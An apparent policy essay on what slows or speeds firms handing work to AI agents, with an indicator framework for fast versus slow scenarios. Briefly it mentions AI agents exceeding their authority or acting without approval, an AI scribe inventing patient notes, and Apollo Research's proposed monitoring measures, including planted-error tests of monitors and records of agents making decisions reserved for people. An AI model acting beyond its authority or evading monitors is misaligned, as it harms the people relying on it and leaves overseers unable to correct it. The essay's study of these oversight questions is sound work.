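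Insurance policies can also reward a firm for keeping a person who adds little. The National Law Review article describes a hypothetical AI scribe that invents a line in a patient's notes, leading to a fatal misdiagnosis. If a physician read the note and missed the error, the hospital's policy should cover it as ordinary malpractice. If the note triggered a prescription automatically, with no human error, coverage is less certain. A hospital might therefore keep physicians signing notes to stay covered, even if they rarely catch mistakes. An absolute exclusion would remove that incentive, because it applies whether or not a physician was involved.

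Insurers have also begun to sell cover for AI errors. The insurer Cowbell plans to offer small and medium-sized American businesses a policy, starting January 1, 2027, for agents that exceed their authority or act without required approval, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Munich Re insures errors by AI models for up to $50 million, and that underwriters often test a system by simulation before they cover it. If such cover becomes cheap, the exclusions will delay the end of human review only until insurers learn to price the risk. The delay could be much longer for AI developers, who want billions of dollars of cover that nobody sells.

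### Human directors

Section 141(b) of Delaware's General Corporation Law, which governs most large American companies, requires every director to be a natural person. The Model Business Corporation Act, on which many other states base their laws, has a similar rule. These rules prevent firms from replacing their directors with AI, but they do not require human staff or managers. Delaware leaves the choice of officers largely to each company's bylaws.

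Some companies have given AI a board seat anyway. National Law Review's *Rogue AI* mentions Icecat, a listed company whose newest "board member" is an AI named Elsa Frozenbrain. Such a title doesn't make software a director in Delaware, where the human directors would still hold the legal power and responsibility.

A human director who signs what AI proposes meets the wording of Section 141(b), but directors also owe the company a duty of care. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court held directors grossly negligent for approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting at which they saw no documents about its value. The following year the state let companies exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies did so. The exemption doesn't protect directors who act in bad faith, for instance by making no attempt to monitor the business.

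Directors who read an AI's summary, ask a few questions and approve its plan would therefore run little personal risk, while those who never looked would run more. Delaware also protects directors who rely in good faith on experts, but the statute describes those experts as persons, and courts have not settled whether it covers reliance on software. The rule ensures that someone holds the post, but as with the fictional officers of 2041, that person may not decide anything.

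Fagan expects managers to become more like trustees who protect property as machines take over business judgment, and courts to judge them more by trust law. He also considers AI that has lost any link to an owner, citing the legal scholar Shawn Bayern, who has argued that software could run a limited liability company with no members. To make somebody accountable, Fagan would let whoever first gains control of such a system own it, with bounties if gaining control costs too much. An insurer would have difficulty using Bayern's structure, because regulators generally examine the people who will run an insurer before they license it.

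### Oversight duties and human sign-off

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI to design it so that people can understand its output, override it and stop it. Companies that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk uses include hiring, firing, and pricing life and health insurance, but not settling storm claims.

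These duties mostly concern review. A person doesn't have to approve each output, so an insurer could comply with a small trained team that watches the system and can switch it off. The Act also mentions automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, so a director who had signed thousands of files without changing any would be poor evidence of effective oversight. The duties were due in August 2026 for most listed uses, but an amending law in force since July moved them to December 2, 2027. AI built into regulated products has until August 2, 2028. If task horizons keep doubling every four months, agents will be able to handle tasks 16 times longer at the end of the 16-month postponement than at its start, and companies will have designed their processes by then.

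Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to banks, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on it. A nominal role for a bank employee therefore did not exempt the process. But Article 22 has exceptions, including one for decisions necessary for a contract, where the customer can ask for a person to intervene. Under that exception, an insurer could let AI agents refuse claims and have people review only the refusals that customers dispute.

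In September 2026 California barred employers from firing people based solely on an AI's decision. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill on automated decisions at work, after business groups opposed it. Such a ban does not stop software from ranking employees and proposing whom to dismiss. Its strength depends on what courts accept as a human decision, and the Meta case suggests that employees will struggle to show that the human played no part.

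California's rule for health insurers is more specific. Since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may refuse, delay or change treatment on grounds of medical necessity. Insurers may still automate approvals, where a mistake costs the company money and does the patient less harm. The rule limits the automation of one type of decision without requiring people to check the rest.

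The effect of such a cap depends on how long the professional spends on each case. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had used software to refuse more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said the process concerned payment for treatment that patients had already received. If ProPublica's figures are right, doctors were signing refusals they could not have read, years before insurers had AI agents. A rule that fixed a minimum review time, or required insurers to publish how often doctors overrule the software, would be harder to comply with in name only.

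### Contracts and dismissals

American dockworkers have the best-known contract against automation. The International Longshoremen's Association, which represents workers at East and Gulf Coast ports, struck for three days in October 2024. Its current contract, which runs until September 30, 2030, bars fully automated equipment and allows partly automated machinery only on terms that protect jobs. It also raises base pay from $39 to $63 an hour over six years, an increase of about 62%, so ports would save more by replacing workers if the restrictions ended.

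The West Coast dockworkers' union, by contrast, accepted automation in earlier contracts in return for pay and other protections, and several terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach now use automated cranes and vehicles. Its current contract expires on July 1, 2028. Both coasts had access to the same machines, so much of the difference between them comes from bargaining.

The screen actors' union SAG-AFTRA struck for 118 days in 2023 and won a contract that ran until June 30, 2026. Studios had to get an actor's consent to a digital replica and pay for it, and had to notify and bargain with the union before using a wholly synthetic performer in a human role. These terms made AI performers slower and more expensive to use but did not ban them. A union with a contract of three to six years has to win such terms again at each renewal, possibly with a weaker strike threat if employers have learned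 to manage without its members.

Unions can also preserve a job after its work is no longer needed. In 1937, American railroads agreed to keep firemen, who had shoveled coal on steam locomotives, on most diesel locomotives. In 1963, a board set up by Congress allowed the railroads to eliminate about 90% of those jobs in freight and yard service. The rule kept firemen employed for about 25 years but did not stop the railroads from switching to diesel.

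Chinese courts have similarly protected employees. A technology company in Hangzhou paid a man named Zhou 25,000 yuan a month to check the output of AI models. When AI took over the checking, the company offered him a lower post at 15,000 yuan, and dismissed him when he refused it. Thubron's *A Chinese court just ruled companies can't fire workers* reports that it offered him 311,695 yuan in severance, about a year's pay. An arbitration panel and two courts sided with Zhou. The appeal court found that the company's choice to automate was not a "major change in objective circumstances" that would let it end his contract. An arbitration panel in Beijing reached a similar conclusion about a map data worker, ruling that his employer had shifted the cost of new technology onto him, according to KIOS's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026).

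The courts treated automation as a strategic choice, so a company under strong competitive pressure might fare better. The Hangzhou court said Zhou's employer lacked grounds such as business downsizing or operational difficulties, and an insurer whose rivals had taken half its customers could probably show both. Employers can also automate lawfully if they negotiate, retrain staff and offer reasonable alternative posts. AI had already taken over Zhou's review work, and the ruling didn't require the company to give it back to a person. Rulings like these delay layoffs and raise their cost, but they don't protect people a company never hires.

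A union can also stop job cuts without going to court, as the one at Commonwealth Bank of Australia did.

### Ways around the rules

Firms sometimes move to avoid a rule. In December 2016, California revoked the registrations of Uber's self-driving test cars because the company would not apply for the required permit, and Uber moved the cars to Arizona within days. It could test there for about fifteen months, until one of the cars killed a pedestrian in March 2018 and Arizona suspended the tests.

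Changing a company's legal home is easier than moving its work. Tesla's shareholders voted in 2024 to reincorporate in Texas after a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package. In March 2025 Delaware relaxed some of its rules on deals with controlling shareholders, partly to keep other companies from leaving. A state that earns fees from companies might respond similarly if they began to object to having human directors, though the Delaware dispute had nothing to do with AI. So far large companies have little reason to object, because a few human directors add very little to their costs.

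A firm can't easily move if its customers, workers or physical assets are in one place. An insurer that sells policies in California needs a California license wherever it keeps its servers. In 2021 South Carolina opened a container terminal at Charleston where state employees ran the cranes. The dockworkers' union claimed the jobs for its members and sued the shipping lines that used the terminal, and most ships stayed away. A federal appeals court sided with the union in 2023. New firms can avoid a union contract much more easily in film production, where anyone with software can start a studio, than in a port.

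Legal and labor constraints therefore seem to slow the move to AI operation most where a regulator or union controls access to something a new entrant needs. Few rules of this kind cover a company's internal work, such as whether a person reads an audit agent's summary. The insurer's license may protect the jobs of its human directors and complaints staff while AI replaces its reviewers.

### Rules that make the handover easier

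Some laws have encouraged automation by settling who is responsible. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law adopted by almost every American state, provides that two computer programs can form a binding contract even if no person has looked at the terms. Without such a rule, a company might have kept someone to approve every automated order in case a supplier later denied that a contract existed. The Chinese court's reasoning in Liang's case would leave more doubt about whether a program's promises are binding, though the two rules cover different situations.

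Payment cards offer a parallel for agents that spend money. Since 1970, federal law has limited an American cardholder's liability for unauthorized credit card use to $50, so customers risk little from theft. Schneier on Security asks whether Visa, which has announced a partnership with OpenAI to build agents that shop for people, will take responsibility when an agent buys something its user didn't want. A clear promise to refund such purchases would probably persuade more customers to let agents buy without asking them first. It would also give the card company a strong interest in making the agents reliable.

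A cap on liability for insurers' agents would weaken the case for reviewers, just as limiting the loss to an agent's own assets would, and customers or taxpayers would bear the rest of the loss. Congress set such a cap for the nuclear industry in 1957, after manufacturers warned that they would not build reactors without protection. It limited liability for an accident to $560 million, with the government paying most of it. Private companies then built dozens of reactors, though they also had other government support, and construction later stalled for reasons the cap didn't address. Some in the AI industry now want a government backstop too, according to Hindustan Times.

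## Which observations would separate the rival scenarios

In July 2025 Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, spent two days at a workshop looking for a forecast about the next few years on which they strongly disagreed, but couldn't find one. That November their two teams listed the points they share in an Asterisk essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

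Both teams thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would match or beat experts on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Neither team would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. Either outcome would therefore be weak evidence for distinguishing the fast scenarios from the slow ones.

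Both teams also expect industries to hand over tasks slowly, as managers come to trust the systems and build workflows around them, until AI can do virtually everything that top people can. Their forecasts differ after that. Larsen, Kokotajlo and Lifland expect progress to accelerate sharply once AI has fully automated AI research, and in the essay their median dates for AI at that level ran from 2030 to 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. They accept that their view will have been wrong if anyone builds and deploys such AI within a decade. That is a clear test, but an insurer that waited for the result would have little time left to prepare.

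Both teams thought AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but that already looks doubtful. Pistillo and colleagues note that in September 2026 OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to produce a machine-verified solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. How independently the agents worked is debatable. Although the result is surprising on both teams' views, it favors the team whose views make it less surprising.

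### How far one observation should move a forecast

Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, puts a number on that difference:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the observation if the fast scenario is right ÷ chance if the slow one is right)

Suppose a reader gives a fast and a slow scenario even odds, then watches for two events. The percentages are invented for illustration, and the fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio.

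| Event | Chance if fast | Chance if slow | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the fast scenario if it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks saturate | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% | 33% |
| Regulated firms drop human sign-off within a year of a capable model | 40% | 5% | 8 | 89% | 39% |

Saturation would barely change the reader's belief in the fast scenario, although it would make far more headlines than an insurer changing its approval rules. The end of human sign-off would raise that belief a lot, because it would be very unlikely in a slow world. If the firms keep their sign-off for the year, the belief falls only to 39%, since most regulated firms might take longer than a year even in a fast world.

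The result depends on the guesses. Someone who thinks firms have a 10% chance of dropping sign-off in the slow scenario gets a ratio of 4 and ends at 80%. Readers can multiply ratios from several observations only if the observations don't share a cause. If banks and insurers both drop sign-off because one law changed, that counts as one observation, and counting it twice would raise the 89% to more than 98%.

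### The metrics the two teams promised

The Common Ground essay ended by saying that the teams were working together on metrics to tell the two futures apart. The AI Futures Project's blog, where it publishes its forecasts and updates, had listed no such metrics by early October 2026.

The closest substitute is CRUX, the group that put an app in Apple's store. Narayanan and Kapoor are members, but none of the *AI 2027* writers is an author of its papers. Kapoor and colleagues started it because benchmark scores can be too high or too low. Any task precise enough to score automatically can also be trained on, which inflates scores. Scores can also be too low because an agent fails a task it could otherwise do when a website asks it to prove that it is human.

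For its second experiment, CRUX devised a test that could separate the rival scenarios. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) call it a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of a research paper that was not yet public, so it could not look up the answer. The paper's own authors, who had spent months on the same question, graded the agent's attempt. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and computers for experiments.

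The authors rejected the two papers, which scored 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours, spent less than half of their budgets and finished early. When AI reviewers criticized the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing the research. A repeat of one test with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar results.

In the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasters all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. If they are right, agents should start to pass shadow evaluations within about a year. If the slow view is right, agents should keep failing. CRUX can repeat the test with new papers and plans to run it on newer models. Two papers are a tiny sample, though, and the graders knew that AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach.

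News that a conference has accepted an AI-written paper is much weaker evidence. Organizers of a leading AI conference sent the same submissions to two committees and found that about half of the papers accepted by one would have been rejected by the other. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the successes. If each paper has a 20% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one of ten is accepted is 89%.

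### Indicators of speed

AI can progress and spread among firms at different speeds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that if progress were rapid but spread slow, outsiders would see little until AI companies decided to release their models. Gradual progress with rapid spread could transform the economy without any dramatic new model. In his slides, Narayanan pairs each stage of a technology with its own kind of evidence: benchmarks for new methods, studies of users' productivity for products, surveys for early adoption, and economic statistics for the later reorganization of work. Benchmark results come first but are the weakest evidence of change inside a firm, such as in an insurer's claims department.

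The best evidence that agents are spreading beyond software work comes from inside an AI company. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the company's legal, finance and recruiting staff began using its agent, Codex, for most of their AI work around April 2026. They started later than other departments but switched much faster. The average lawyer or recruiter there now generates more than 85% of their AI output with Codex.

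| Indicator | Fast scenarios | Slow scenarios | Latest reading | Who measures it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lag between a capable model and the end of review | Months | Years, with audits of samples replacing full review | None; Allianz's automatic handling of almost half its German pet claims is the nearest | Nobody |
| Ratio of the 50% to the 80% task horizon | Steady or shrinking, so reliable agents soon follow capable ones | Growing, as capability outruns reliability | About 10 for Claude Opus 4.6 | METR |
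| Human review time per item | Falls to seconds, then to nothing | Stays at minutes for the items people still read | 1.2 seconds per refusal at Cigna, on ProPublica's disputed figures from 2023 | Nobody regularly |
| Spread beyond software | Other departments hand over work a year or two after programmers | Other departments take AI's advice for a decade or more | Rapid inside OpenAI; in McKinsey's survey, at most about 12% of firms scaling agents in any one function | OpenAI for itself, McKinsey for others |
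| Market share of new AI-run firms | Several percent of some market within a few years of the first such firm | Close to zero for a decade or more | None; a few start-ups without employees | Nobody |

The lag between an agent becoming capable and an insurer dropping its human reviewers depends on when the agent is judged capable. If the insurer's decision to drop its reviewers is the proof that the agent was ready, the lag is always zero. A fairer starting date is the day the agent first passes a fixed test, such as a set of old claims with known outcomes. The end date is also uncertain, because a firm can keep requiring a human signature after its staff have stopped reviewing claims, leaving no record of when they stopped.

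The ratio between AI agents' 50% and 80% time horizons, the lengths of task they complete at those success rates, currently favors the slow scenarios. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that the 80% horizon is the more useful guide to how much work a firm can hand over without review. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR gives about 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about 10. A year earlier, the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 55 minutes and 20 minutes, a ratio of less than 3. If horizons double every four months, the delay before an agent does at 80% what it now does at 50% has grown from about six months to more than thirteen.

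But METR enlarged its set of tasks between the two measurements, and the 12-hour figure is very uncertain. If the true value were 5 hours, the bottom of METR's range, and the 80% horizon were unchanged, the ratio would be about 4. Even an accurate ratio would not measure performance at the success rates of 99% and above that an insurer needs before it stops checking.

Review time can fall for good or bad reasons. An insurer's reviewer may spend 20 seconds on a claim because the software highlights the one doubtful line, or because she has stopped reading. Only a test of whether she still catches errors can show which.

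Figures for AI use measure activity, which can grow without any transfer of authority. By June 2026 the median user in OpenAI's customer support department produced 32 times as much AI output as in November 2025, and the median user in its legal department 13 times as much. A lawyer who asks for ten drafts instead of one multiplies her AI output by ten but still chooses which one to use. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* put the research organization at 3.1 agent workdays for each human workday in mid-August, when people still set the priorities and judged the results. By November the figure was 5.7. Pistillo and colleagues consider such ratios close to useless by now, because agents generate so much work that any comparison with people is inflated.

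A count of AI-run firms would miss those with a nominal human director, which may be most of them. It would also include firms such as Andon Labs' shop, whose owner keeps it open as an experiment. Sales would be a better measure than registrations, since registering a company with no customers costs almost nothing.

### Indicators of what drives the change

The order in which firms switch to AI operation is the best clue to why they switch. Suppose twenty insurers can all buy the same new claims agent. If the agent has crossed a threshold, many of them should drop their reviewers within a few months of its release, including any that have no serious rivals. If competition is the cause, one insurer should switch first, followed by those that lose customers to it, while insurers in other regions wait. If the cause is strategic choice, insurers with similar customers, rivals and software should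 make different choices, and some should change their minds.

| Driver | Expected pattern | Reading so far | What else could produce the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive pressure | Firms follow close rivals, soonest where customers switch easily | Almost no large companies mention a race to deploy AI in their public documents | Fashion, or a consultant who sells the same plan to one firm after another |
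| Capability threshold | Many firms move together after a model release, whether or not they have rivals | Several departments at OpenAI switched to agents at about the same time, but under one management | A price cut, a change in the law or new insurance cover in the same months |
| Strategic choice | Similar firms diverge, and some reverse | Klarna and Commonwealth Bank took work back; East and West Coast ports struck different bargains over automation | Differences that outsiders can't see, such as the quality of a firm's records |

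No statistical agency, regulator or research group publishes the dates needed to complete this table. Insurance regulators could collect them, and so could the companies that sell AI agents, since they can see whether a customer has switched off the approval step.

Firms without competitors are especially informative, as AT&T was for telephone switching. Suppose a state-owned monopoly insurer drops its reviewers within six months of a model's release. To use invented numbers again, the chance of this might be 50% if thresholds drive the handover, 15% if choice does and 5% if competition does. Someone who started with equal belief in all three explanations would then give thresholds a probability of 71%, choice 21% and competition 7%.

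Countries could diverge as well as firms. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI will spread smoothly and meet little opposition. It predicts open conflict that varies with each society's institutions and history, partly because public debate already presents AI as a route either to abundance or to extinction. If so, branches of one insurance group in different countries should end up with different levels of human review, even when they use the same software for the same type of claim. Allianz's German and Australian operations don't provide this test, because the published examples cover sick pets in Germany and spoiled food in Australia.

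Governments can also remove obstacles on purpose. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, by dkalish, points out that in *AI 2027* the United States and China create special economic zones without some of the barriers that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to slow adoption. A real zone would help test whether regulation slows firms down. If insurers inside it dropped their reviewers and similar insurers outside did not, regulation was holding them back. If neither group did, the obstacle lay in the software or in the firms.

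### The measures that Apollo Research proposes

Pistillo and colleagues want AI developers to report a standard set of measures to the US government's center for AI standards. They worry that companies may lose control of their agents, but some of the measures would also show how quickly human roles are becoming nominal.

One such observation is the share of planted errors that get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. American airport security already tests its baggage screeners this way, by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto their screens. Medical laboratories likewise have to process samples whose true results are known only to those testing the laboratory. Apollo Research has run such tests on the AI monitors of Anthropic and OpenAI, but nobody has published one for the people who review what those monitors flag.

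An insurer could plant 200 faulty files among a month's claims. Suppose the auditing agent flags 180, the reviewers correct 144 of those and approve the other 36, and a random check finds 4 of the 20 that the agent missed. Then 52 faults, or 26%, reach customers. Testing the auditing agent alone would have shown only that it catches 90%. In normal work, the share reaching customers would probably be higher, since people pay more attention when they suspect a test. Reviewers can also do badly because the planted errors were too obscure for anyone to find.

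Pistillo and colleagues would also time the whole response, from an agent's action through the monitor's flag and a person's review to the repair. A surge in flags would strain this process. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and staff cleared 50 a week, as Anthropic's do now, they would need almost two years, though a company would presumably find more reviewers. For an insurer, the surge comes after a hurricane, when customers are least willing to wait. If insurers mostly drop review in such weeks and never restore it, human latency is probably why.

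The proposal includes a list of decisions that only a person may authorize, and a record of every time an agent made one anyway. The AL0 to AL5 ratings would cover each category of task, with a warning wherever AI leads every task in a line of research. Companies would also disclose how much computing power agents can use for experiments without asking permission. Existing lists of research tasks are not enough for this. For example, Epoch AI's list covers what to ship but not whether to relax the monitoring of agents.

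A published list of the decisions a company reserves for humans would be useful mainly because it would show when each decision was removed. Removals soon after a rival's would suggest competition, and removals soon after a new model's release would suggest a threshold. But a company could keep a long list and have humans approve everything on it, so the list is weak evidence without the planted-error tests.

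### Forecasters' published markers

The AI Futures Project publishes its own markers and grades its forecasts against them, which few forecasters do. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues used three markers to estimate when the automated coder will arrive: task horizons, coding uplift and the revenue of the leading AI company.

Coding uplift is the measure closest to what the camps disagree about, but much of the evidence for it is self-reported. In Anthropic's surveys, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. That growth rate is right if employees always exaggerate the gain by the same proportion, but too high if they exaggerate more as the tools become more impressive. METR has found that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

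Revenue is easier to check, and so far it has grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. But it is a poor way to separate the camps, because both expect AI to matter at least as much as the internet, so very large sales would fit either view. Revenue also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company reserves for its customers.

Kokotajlo got similar dates from the three markers, but he had guessed the inputs to each, and he and his co-authors admit that they may have leaned unconsciously toward their existing views. The similar dates are therefore weaker evidence than they would be if three separate teams had estimated them.

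The AI Futures Project's estimate of how closely reality is following *AI 2027* has a similar weakness, since it averages markers that separate the camps with others that don't. In February, when the overall figure was 65%, Second Thoughts observed that it mostly reflected benchmark scores and data center construction, while AI's speed-up of research was only 17% of the predicted level. The forecasters were most wrong about how prominent AI would be in public opinion, where their chosen survey showed no change.

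If the automated coder arrives later than forecast, the forecasters may have misjudged the technology, or governments and companies may have held it back, a possibility the forecasts leave out. Readers will be able to distinguish these explanations only if someone also records when governments and companies pause development.

For firms outside the AI industry, the clearest dated prediction to check is the scenario's claim that AI will do a quarter of 2024's remote jobs by October 2027. At 75% of the scenario's pace, counted from its publication, AI would reach that share around August 2028. Both camps expected early 2029 to look much like today, with people still doing most jobs, so if AI is doing a quarter of those remote jobs by then, change will have been faster than either camp thought likely. If it isn't, that would be only weak evidence for the slow scenarios.

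### The data nobody collects

Surveys ask firms whether they use AI, and the more detailed ones ask what they use it for. No large survey asks whether AI's work reaches customers before a person has checked it. The U.S. Census Bureau already surveys 1.2 million businesses and could add that question. Asking it every few months would show whether firms start sending unchecked AI work to customers at about the same time after a new model is released, though managers might not know the answer for every department.

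An insurer's own systems hold better information, including when a reviewer opened a file, when she approved it and whether she changed anything. A regulator could use these records to work out review times, the share of proposals that people alter and the month when human review of each type of claim ended. It could ask for the same figures when an insurer brings reviewers back, to track reversals as well as removals.

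To learn why an insurer acted, a regulator would need the papers its board received before the decision, because survey answers and software logs would not show the reason. Those papers may mention a rival's prices, a successful trial or neither. Firms would also adapt to the measurements. If a regulator began to question any claim that a person had approved in under a minute, reviewers could leave each file open a little longer before approving it.
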